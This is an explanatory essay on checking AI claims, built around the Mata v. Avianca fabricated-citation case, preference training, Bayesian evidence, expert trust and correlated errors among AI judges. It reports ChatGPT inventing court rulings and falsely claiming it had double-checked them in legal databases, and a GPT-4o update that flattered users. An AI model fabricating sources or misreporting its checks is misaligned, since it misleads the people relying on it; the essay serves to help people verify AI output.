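# Checking an AI's claims: independent evidence and the AI's own justifications

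## Two ways to check what an AI says

A person can check an AI system's factual claim by judging the reasons the system gives for it, or by looking at something the system did not produce, such as a public record, a measurement or a test result. Lawyers, programmers, mathematicians and scientists who use AI constantly choose between these two checks, mostly without noticing. The checks can give opposite results, as they did in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit before a federal court in New York in 2022 and 2023.

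Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted earlier rulings in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for such rulings, and it provided some. On March 1, 2023, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed a document that relied on them. The most prominent was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which appeared to be a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

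There was no such ruling. The judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed the affair in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* after questioning the lawyers under oath. Avianca's lawyers had reported within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases. Castel searched too, failed to find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They sent excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit then confirmed that *Varghese* was not authentic, and that nobody of that name had been a party there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number on the *Varghese* excerpt belonged to a different case. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

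Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces the exchange. When he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT said yes and gave a full citation. When he asked for its source, it apologised for earlier confusion and said it had double-checked and found the case, which he could look up in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said no. Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked these questions, and Castel held the conflict against him. The programmer Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, pointed out that ChatGPT had no way of double-checking anything.

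### Claim, justification, evidence, verifier

A *claim* is a statement by an AI that can be true or false, as distinct from the reasons the AI gives for it. Here the claim was that *Varghese* exists.

A *justification* is whatever the AI offers in support of its claim. ChatGPT offered a case caption, a citation in the right format, the names of judges, passages of legal reasoning and, when Schwartz pressed, the assurance about Westlaw. Schwartz told the court that details like these had made the cases sound authentic.

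A working definition of *independent evidence* is evidence that the AI could not make favourable if the claim were false. The Eleventh Circuit's files meet this definition because nothing ChatGPT wrote could add a ruling to them. The sentence about Westlaw named a good source, but it was still part of the justification because it only described a check that someone would have to run to learn the result.

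The *verifier* is the person, or the tool a person uses, that decides whether to accept the claim. *Mata* had several verifiers. LoDuca read the filing for style and did not look at any of the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases. Schwartz had some independent evidence but explained it away. He testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, though Castel could not tell whether this was before the March filing or only before the second one, in April. Schwartz described his reaction to the missing cases as "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

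Those excuses are plausible in themselves. A failed search is only weak evidence that a case doesn't exist if the database has gaps, and his firm's subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. A failed search in Westlaw is much stronger evidence, because a published ruling of a federal appeals court ought to turn up there. The excuses became less plausible once Avianca's lawyers had found nothing, and he should have abandoned them when Castel ordered copies.

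Judging the justification could also have worked here. Castel read the text of *Varghese* that the lawyers had submitted and called its legal analysis "gibberish". The text begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. The second man goes bankrupt under one chapter of the bankruptcy code and, some pages later, under a different one. A reader who knew federal law would have become suspicious without searching a database. But this check depended on the reader having that knowledge, and Schwartz had always practised in state courts. It also depended on the forgery being bad, whereas the clerk's answer would have been the same however well ChatGPT wrote.

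A check may also confirm only part of what the user needs to know. Finding a case in a database shows that it exists, but not that it helps Mata. Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database, but Castel found that almost none of the real decisions in the filing supported the points for which the lawyers had cited them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong claim (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong claims that a verifier accepts. If an AI gives 100 wrong answers and the verifier accepts 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

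That number is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the same verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, she accepts 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so a little under 5% of the answers she accepts are wrong. If the AI gets only 500 right, she accepts 450 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so about 31% of the answers she accepts are wrong, even though she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

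A low false positive rate means little by itself, because someone who rejects every claim has a rate of zero and learns nothing from the AI. The two errors, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, trade off against each other, and which is worse depends on the job. A lawyer who wrongly rejects a real case loses one argument, but may have to explain to a judge why a filing cites an invented one.

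Programs used as verifiers make both errors too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) concerns automatic checkers of mathematics answers, including a simple one that compares the final answer with the known solution. The paper treats false positives and false negatives as systematic features of such checkers, to be modelled explicitly. A false negative could arise when the program rejects a right answer because it does not recognise the form in which it is written.

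### What training rewards

A chatbot's justifications read well partly because of how developers train it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further so that people will find its answers useful. *Preference training* teaches a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI (2022) used for the first version of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described the method earlier that year for a sibling model, InstructGPT. After initial training on example answers that people wrote, the method has three steps.

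1. **People rate answers.** The model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its labelling work, and the prompts for this step numbered about 33,000.
2. **A reward model learns the ratings.** The *reward model* is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which predicts how people would rate the answer.
3. **The model learns to score well.** It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future.

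The second step usually rests on a simple formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their survey of the method. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The third step normally includes a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. This is because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained too hard against it can exploit its weaknesses.

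The formula has no term for truth, which affects the result only through the raters' preferences, if at all. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset of ratings. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that it is good to verify with recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was also more accurate, but the dataset records only the preference. The rater may have rewarded the correct name, the greater length, or the sensible-sounding caveat, and the reward model cannot tell which from a single comparison.

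A rater who doesn't know the right answer and has no time to look it up can reward only what seems true. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it launched ChatGPT, writing that there was "currently no source of truth" during this stage of training and that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in a 2023 talk that the method relied on human approval, that is, on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

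Preference training is not necessarily bad for accuracy overall. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on tasks where the answer should contain only information from a text in the prompt. It made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they had started from. The invented court cases may also have other causes. OpenAI later attributed models' plausible falsehoods to standard training and evaluation, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Whether preference training makes *wrong* answers more convincing is a separate question that experiments can test.

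The alternative is to train on outcomes that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The training loop stays much the same, but a checking function replaces the reward model. It returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise, regardless of how well the answer is worded. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution. For code, it runs tests. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rewards from rules or verifiers have become the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning in language models.

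But they need a task with a checkable outcome, and much of what people ask a chatbot to do doesn't have one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, because a model in training can more easily find flaws in a learned reward. It concedes that this is usually hard to do for open-ended helpfulness. For such tasks, some developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another AI score the answer on each. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the drawback of this approach, which is that it depends strongly on the quality of the verifier, here the AI judge.

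Commercial systems mix these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company considers when it sets rewards, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The post followed an update to GPT-4o that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had been limiting this behaviour.

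So a user cannot tell from an answer's text which signal shaped it most. Even a program-checked reward, as *Tulu 3* describes it, depends only on the final answer. The reward is the same even if the explanation is muddled or has little to do with why the answer is right.

### Why people rely on justifications anyway

Schwartz used ChatGPT because his firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account and the database it did have had failed him on federal cases. He agreed under questioning that the chatbot became his "last resort". This predicament is common. An AI's justification comes free with its answer and takes a minute to read, while independent evidence may take a subscription, an afternoon in an archive or a year of laboratory work. For some claims, such as forecasts or advice about which of two legal strategies is wiser, there is nothing to look up yet.

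Checking an AI's claims against independent sources has become somewhat easier since 2023. OpenAI now states on its help pages that ChatGPT's web search tools are on by default, so an answer can include links to real pages. Readers can open the links and compare the pages with the claim, but those who don't are relying on the AI's description of its sources, much as Schwartz did.

An AI's justification can also contain real information, which is a better reason to check it than convenience. Someone who could never have found a proof or calculation may still be able to follow each line and see that it works. A weak argument can reveal that a claim is false, as the text of *Varghese* did for Castel. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that attorneys remain responsible for ensuring that their filings are accurate.

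Someone who demanded independent evidence for every claim would lose much of what makes AI systems useful. But if they accepted every good argument instead, they would eventually believe a more carefully written fabrication than *Varghese*. When does a good argument from an AI give reason to believe its claim, and when is something else needed?

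## What a convincing argument is worth as evidence

A convincing argument from an AI is a reason to believe its claim only if such an argument would have been less likely had the claim been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows how strong a reason it is. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

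posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | claim true) / P(E | claim false)

E is the evidence, and the prior and posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true before and after the verifier sees E. P(E | claim true) is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the evidence was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds stay the same.

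Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of an AI's claims are true, so the prior odds are 1. The AI's arguments convince a verifier of 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a convincing argument should raise her belief in a claim from 50% to 75%. The developer then trains the AI further to win approval, and its arguments now convince her of 95% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. The ratio drops to about 1.36, so a convincing argument should raise her belief to only about 58%. Suppose she also has a test that 95% of true claims and 5% of false claims pass. Its ratio is 19, so a pass should raise her belief from 50% to 95%. The last column below shows the same calculation for a claim that looked unlikely at the start.

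| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 50% | Belief after, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument convinces, before the extra training | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| Argument convinces, after the extra training | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 58% | 25% |
| Claim passes the test | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 83% |

If the verifier accepts whatever convinces her, the probability in the "if false" column is her false positive rate. The extra training made her slightly more likely to accept true claims, but she learns less from being convinced.

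An argument that fails to convince her is also evidence. Before the extra training, the arguments for 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones failed to convince her, so an unconvincing argument should lower her belief in a claim from 50% to 12.5%. After the training, the figures are 5% and 30%, and an unconvincing argument should still lower her belief to about 14%. Unconvincing arguments therefore remain informative, but she sees fewer of them.

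### Does training for approval weaken arguments?

The drop from 3 to 1.36 was an assumption. The case for expecting something like it in real systems runs as follows:

1. The verifier judges arguments partly by their appearance.
2. Training selected the AI for producing answers that people accept.
3. This selection raises acceptance of false claims more than acceptance of true ones.
4. So the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument falls towards 1.

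The first premise may not hold for an expert who follows every step. A valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so someone who checks all the premises and inferences has little need to go by appearance. If she accepts 95% of the arguments for true claims and misses the flaw in only 5% of those for false ones, her reading is as good as the test in the table, but she has to stay that accurate even on the fortieth argument of the day. She also has to check the premises as well as the logic, because a lawyer could have agreed with all the reasoning in a well-written *Varghese* even though the case did not exist.

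The second premise is true of preference training, and less true of training that rewards only a correct final answer. Commercial systems use both. The people who rated the answers also differ from the person now reading them, so an AI that learned to satisfy hurried contractors may have learned tricks that don't work on a specialist who looks for different things.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. One reason to believe it is that acceptance of true claims often has little room to rise. A verifier who already accepts 90% of the AI's true claims can reach 100% at most, which raises the numerator by a ninth. If she starts by accepting 30% of its false claims, the denominator can more than triple. The argument also works with a weaker premise. If acceptance rises by 20 percentage points for both kinds of claim, from 60% to 80% for true ones and from 20% to 40% for false ones,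 the ratio still falls from 3 to 2.

On the other hand, true claims may be easier to argue for. Real facts agree with one another because they describe the same world, whereas an AI defending a false claim has to invent some facts and keep them consistent. A verifier may also be rejecting many true claims because the AI explains them badly. If training for approval makes the explanations clearer, it could raise her acceptance of true claims from 30% to 90% and of false ones from 10% to 20%. The ratio of true to false acceptance rates would rise from 3 to 4.5. Whether training raises or lowers this ratio has to be measured, and experiments on preference training have done so.

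Training for approval may also make the AI right more often, as it seems to have done for InstructGPT on the tasks where it made up less information than GPT-3. Greater accuracy raises the prior odds but doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Suppose the AI in the example is now right 80% of the time instead of 50%. A convincing argument then raises the verifier's confidence from 80% to about 84%, compared with the 75% she could reach before. She is right to trust the AI more, but almost all of her confidence should come from its general accuracy rather than the argument. With the weaker arguments, the AI has to be right about 69% of the time for a convincing argument to bring her back to 75%.

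This matters most for unusual claims. An AI's general accuracy is a poor guide to questions unlike the ones it was tested on, and those are the questions where readers most want to rely on its argument.

### Trusting an expert whose reasoning you cannot check

People had this problem with human experts long before AI. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice can check an expert's *exoteric* statements, but much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning the novice can't tell whether it is true.

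Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify belief. In *direct argumentative justification*, the listener gains good reason to believe the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. Novices can rarely do this, because many of the premises are esoteric and the experts dispute how strongly they support the conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the listener infers from how well someone argues that she probably knows more, and is therefore probably right. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert answers every point her opponent makes and the opponent never answers hers. A novice who can't judge any of the answers may still reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise.

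Goldman considers quick and smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. He cites Scott Brewer's warning in the *Yale Law Journal* that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Preference training creates something close to such a market. It can make an AI's answers sound better without adding knowledge, which undermines the first step of the indirect inference. It does much less harm to direct justification, where the listener has checked the premises and doesn't rely on how they sounded. An AI answering a question also usually has no opponent, so the reader doesn't see whether anyone could rebut it.

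Arguments are the first of five sources of evidence that Goldman lists for a novice. The second is agreement from other experts, and here he uses the likelihood ratio himself. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and the novice learns that Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds

P(Y agrees | X believes it, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it, claim false)

to the calculation, as a further factor by which to multiply the odds. If Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the factor is 1 and the agreement is worthless, even though Y doesn't always follow. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The agreement counts only if Y had some chance of noticing the error that X missed. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general.

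Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT said the invented cases were real each time he asked, so a "yes" was about as likely for a fake case as for a real one and gave him little evidence. Asking a second chatbot would have been better, though perhaps not by much if both were trained on the same material. Goldman notes that human experts in one field often share their influences too.

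His third source is what other experts think of the expert, including formal credentials, and the fourth is evidence of interests and bias. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. Suppose half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Of every 100 company-sponsored studies, 95 avoided one, including at least 45 of the 50 whose drugs deserved it. A company-sponsored study was then at most about 1.1 times as likely to avoid an unfavourable conclusion when the drug didn't deserve one as when it did. For the nonprofit studies, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 4.2. The companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, which would change these figures. But when much of the possible news is bad,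 good news from a source that almost always reports good news can only be weak evidence.

The last source is the expert's track record. Goldman thinks it may be the best of the five because anyone can sometimes later check a claim that only an expert can assess today, such as a predicted eclipse. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects to the whole approach because applying such criteria well enough to escape scepticism takes expertise. This objection seems fair when the task is judging who won a technical debate, but less convincing when it is looking up who paid for a study.

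Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is often rational to rely on experts without seeing their evidence. In his formula, B, who relies on an expert A, has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the proposition. B may be unable to do the research, judge its quality or even understand it. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The group that analysed about a third of the data worked on it for about 60 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. If B had to assess all such evidence personally, B could believe very little, and much of that would be crude and untested.

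So the demand that people should always judge the reasons for themselves is too strong. But Hardwig's formula applies only if B has good reason to think that A has actually done the inquiry. A detailed legal citation from a colleague usually shows that the colleague has looked something up, whereas ChatGPT could write one without looking anything up.

Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer because the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. He adds that such suspicions matter less among equals, who can test each other's arguments and will discover the bias. The same goes for an AI's training. A mathematician who can follow a proof has little reason to care whether the system that wrote it was trained to please people, but someone who can't follow it has strong reason to.

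### Cheap talk and statements that someone can check

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from an informed speaker who has interests of his own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and sends a message, after which the receiver takes an action that affects both. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't verify them.

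An invented example shows how someone with a reason to exaggerate can still credibly give rough information. A seller knows his product's quality, which is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, and the seller wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If buyers believed exact scores, sellers would add 10 points. If buyers then subtracted 10, sellers would add 20, and exact scores would soon be useless. But the seller can still credibly say "poor" (below 30) or "good" (30 or above), which lead the buyer to estimate 15 or 65. A seller whose product scores exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Sellers below 30 do better with "poor" and sellers above 30 do better with "good", so neither has a reason to lie.

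Sobel and Crawford found that this pattern holds generally. The sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and communication becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike. In the example, a seller who wants to mislead by only 2 points can credibly distinguish up to five ranges, while one who wants to mislead by 25 or more can convey nothing.

In the cheap-talk model, a sender who gains from being believed regardless of the truth sends the most persuasive message in every case, so his message is worthless as evidence. The model is useful even if an AI wants nothing, because training for approval pushes its answers in roughly the direction that an approval-seeking sender would choose. But real AI systems don't follow this strategy perfectly, and much of what they write is accurate because they learned from accurate text.

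The other branch of this theory assumes that the sender can hide information but can't lie about it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. The buyer can then treat silence as evidence against the product. Suppose products have grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and every seller can show a certificate of his grade for free.

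1. If no seller shows his certificate, buyers expect the average grade, 3. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 lose by this, so they show theirs.
2. Only grades 1, 2 and 3 are now silent, and their average is 2. Sellers with grade 3 show their certificates.
3. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with grade 2 do the same.
4. Now only grade 1 is silent, and buyers treat any silent seller as having the worst product.

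Milgrom's general proof is shorter. A seller can always disclose everything, so whatever he does instead must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so they can't be too high either, and the buyer learns everything relevant. Milgrom notes that this is essentially Sanford Grossman's argument, published in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

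Castel's order to produce copies of the rulings worked on the same principle. A lawyer who relies on a real case can easily supply a copy, so failing to supply one is strong evidence that the case doesn't exist.

For an AI and a busy reader, however, most of the assumptions fail. An AI can misreport, for example by attaching a real link to a claim that the linked page doesn't support. Unless someone opens the link, the reference is only another unverified claim.

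The reader also has to know what the AI could have disclosed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, so buyers can't distinguish him from a seller with no result. Suppose that half of all products are good and that 40% of tests are inconclusive. Of 100 sellers, 30 announce good results. The other 70 stay silent: 30 have bad results and 40 have no result. Of those 40, 20 have good products, so a silent seller's product has about a 29% chance of being good. If every test worked, only sellers with bad results would stay silent and that chance would be zero, so inconclusive tests help those sellers. A reader is in the buyer's position when an AI mentions no contrary evidence, because the AI may have found some and left it out, found none, or never looked.

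Attention is another limit, because a buyer may be able to take in only some of the available facts. Milgrom finds an equilibrium for this case in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer protects herself by assuming that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one she has seen, but to do this she needs to know how many facts there are. Two excellent results are good evidence if there were only five in total, but could easily be luck if there were five hundred. The reader of an AI's answer often doesn't know the total.

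Finally, the reader has to be suspicious enough to count a speaker's silence against them. Schwartz did the opposite and thought of innocent reasons why he couldn't find the text of *Varghese*. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between speakers can make up for a listener's lack of suspicion. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competing speakers, but that competition is not generally enough for one who lacks sophistication or information. It can help if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, which is part of the appeal of having two AIs argue against each other.

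A reader can restore some of the pressure to disclose by asking for something that is easy to supply if the claim is true, and counting a failure to supply it against the claim. She then needs to check what she receives, as Castel did with the copies he had ordered.

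## What makes evidence independent of the AI

Evidence about an AI's claim is independent to the degree that the AI cannot make a favourable result more likely when the claim is false. In the earlier table, 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones generally pass the test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19. If only 5% of one AI's false claims pass, the test is fully independent of that AI. If 40% of them pass, perhaps because the AI chose an easy version of the test, the ratio falls to about 2.4. If the AI can get every claim through, true or false, the ratio is 1 and a pass provides no evidence that the claim is true.

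An AI can make its false claims more likely to pass a test without changing the test. If it has learned a popular myth that the checker also believes, its false claims will tend to be ones that the checker misses, even if neither of them intends this.

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) similarly argues that a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. Severity is broader than independence because it covers every reason a test might miss an error, not only those the AI contributes. A coin toss is completely independent of the AI but provides no evidence about its claim, so the verifier also needs a check that would probably catch an error.

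Evidence can be independent of the AI even when the AI takes part in the check. In an *interactive proof*, a concept from complexity theory, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover it can't trust. The system is *sound* if no prover can make the verifier accept a false statement, except with some small probability, even though the prover may supply almost all the material. Machine-checked mathematical proofs offer similar protection against false statements.

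### Four points of influence

Suppose an AI claims that a new fertiliser increases tomato harvests. It can influence a check of this claim at four points:

1. **Choosing the test.** The AI proposes a trial on exhausted soil, where almost any fertiliser would help.
2. **Producing the data.** It supplies figures from its own simulation of tomato plants.
3. **Recording the result.** Gardeners weigh real tomatoes, but the AI copies the weights into a spreadsheet and leaves out some of the bad plots.
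4. **Interpreting the result.** The harvest doesn't improve, and the AI blames the weather.

Closing off one of these points may not help much if another stays open. Independent gardeners don't make a trial useful if any fertiliser would pass it. Schwartz's searches for *Varghese* gave genuine, unfavourable results, but he explained them away.

### How genuine results mislead

An AI's influence over the choice of test is easy to overlook because every result it reports may be real. Scientists often call a result statistically significant if there would be at most a 5% chance of a result at least that strong when there is no effect. Suppose a supplement does nothing for memory and an AI arranges 20 separate tests of it. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the chance that at least one is significant is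 about 64%. The AI can then report only a significant test, even though its participants are real and its arithmetic is correct.

Suppose each test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the supplement works. A favourable result from a single test chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises belief from 50% to 94%. With 20 tests to choose from, at least one favourable result is almost certain if the supplement works and 64% likely if it doesn't. The ratio is now about 1.6, so belief should rise only to 61%. If the reader learned that one test had succeeded and 19 had failed, she could be nearly certain that the supplement doesn't work, because about 16 tests should succeed if it does.

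These figures assume that chance affects each test separately. Twenty analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance of at least one false success is usually below 64%, though still above 5% unless the analyses always agree. A reader can also compensate by requiring a stricter significance level for each test, but only if she knows how many tests were run. At 0.25% per test, 20 tests of a useless supplement produce at least one success just under 5% of the time.

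### Some hard cases

When an AI cites a study printed years ago in a medical journal to show that a treatment works, the journal is independent evidence of what the study reported, because the AI cannot change what was printed. It is weaker evidence that the treatment works, because the AI picked the study and may have passed over 19 others that found no benefit. The reader can recover some of the independence by searching for other studies herself.

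When an AI designs an experiment that people run, the design can favor the AI's claim even if the staff are honest. Suppose an AI claims that a herbal tea cures insomnia and suggests giving it to people who slept badly last week. Many of them will sleep better this week anyway, because they joined when their sleep was unusually bad, so the staff would record an improvement even if the tea were useless. If the AI had suggested giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a similar-tasting tea instead, its role in the design would hardly matter, because a useless tea would usually do no better than the other one. Whoever approves a design can work out what results to expect if the claim is false before anyone collects data.

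When an AI writes both a program and its test, the two may share a mistake. For example, an AI that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a calendar program that wrongly counts 1900 as one, and may write a test that expects the same wrong answer. The program will then pass the test despite the error. Such a test can still catch mistakes the AI made only in the program.

Rerunning the AI's own script shows whether it produces the number the AI reported, so a rerun would expose an invented number. But if the script counts every patient twice, the rerun will repeat that error.

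Using a second model to check an AI's claims looks more independent than the other checks because the first AI doesn't control the second one's answer. Its independence depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Take two checks that each miss 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the false claims that got past the first, so only 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same claims, the second check catches nothing new and 20% get through. In general, the share that both miss is

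m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The table also assumes that each check accepts 90% of true claims, with the same correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Both accept a false claim | Both accept a true claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
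| 0 | 4% | 81% | 20.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% | 7.1 | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 82% |

A single check has a ratio of 4.5 by itself, so a second check with identical errors adds nothing.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grading model scored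 too high, because any errors they shared with it counted as correct.

Flawed questions may explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got "wrong", and attributed some of the agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test. But later studies with other tasks also found strong correlations.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected figures would have been fewer than one item and 99.99%. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the errors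 are debatable. Still, differences in difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with that correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

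The newest models still seem to make many of the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Two judges that each err on 8% of the pairs would both err on 0.6% of them if their errors were independent, but on nearly 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

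The evidence is mixed on how much a checker from another company helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of models to validate product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges in the same model family and 0.34 between judges in different families. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, however, top models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. Weaker models' errors were more distinctive, and adding five small models to a panel of six top ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three top models from different companies, so a checker that errs independently may still err too often to improve a panel's accuracy.

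Voting can still help, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A second model's agreement is usually some evidence that a claim is true, but weaker evidence than a count of votes suggests. Its disagreement can be more useful, because two models that contradict each other can't both be right, so the verifier knows which claim to check. A second model that searches a court's records also gives her more independent evidence than one that answers from memory, provided she can see what it found, because the extra independence comes from the records.

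### Does varied evidence confirm more strongly?

Philosophers of science have long held the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which says that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than more evidence of the same kind, other things being equal. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) show that the reasoning behind the thesis works when the pieces of evidence are probabilistically independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, which is why two checks with ratios of 4.5 reached 20.3 in the table. Using different materials or instruments doesn't guarantee this independence.

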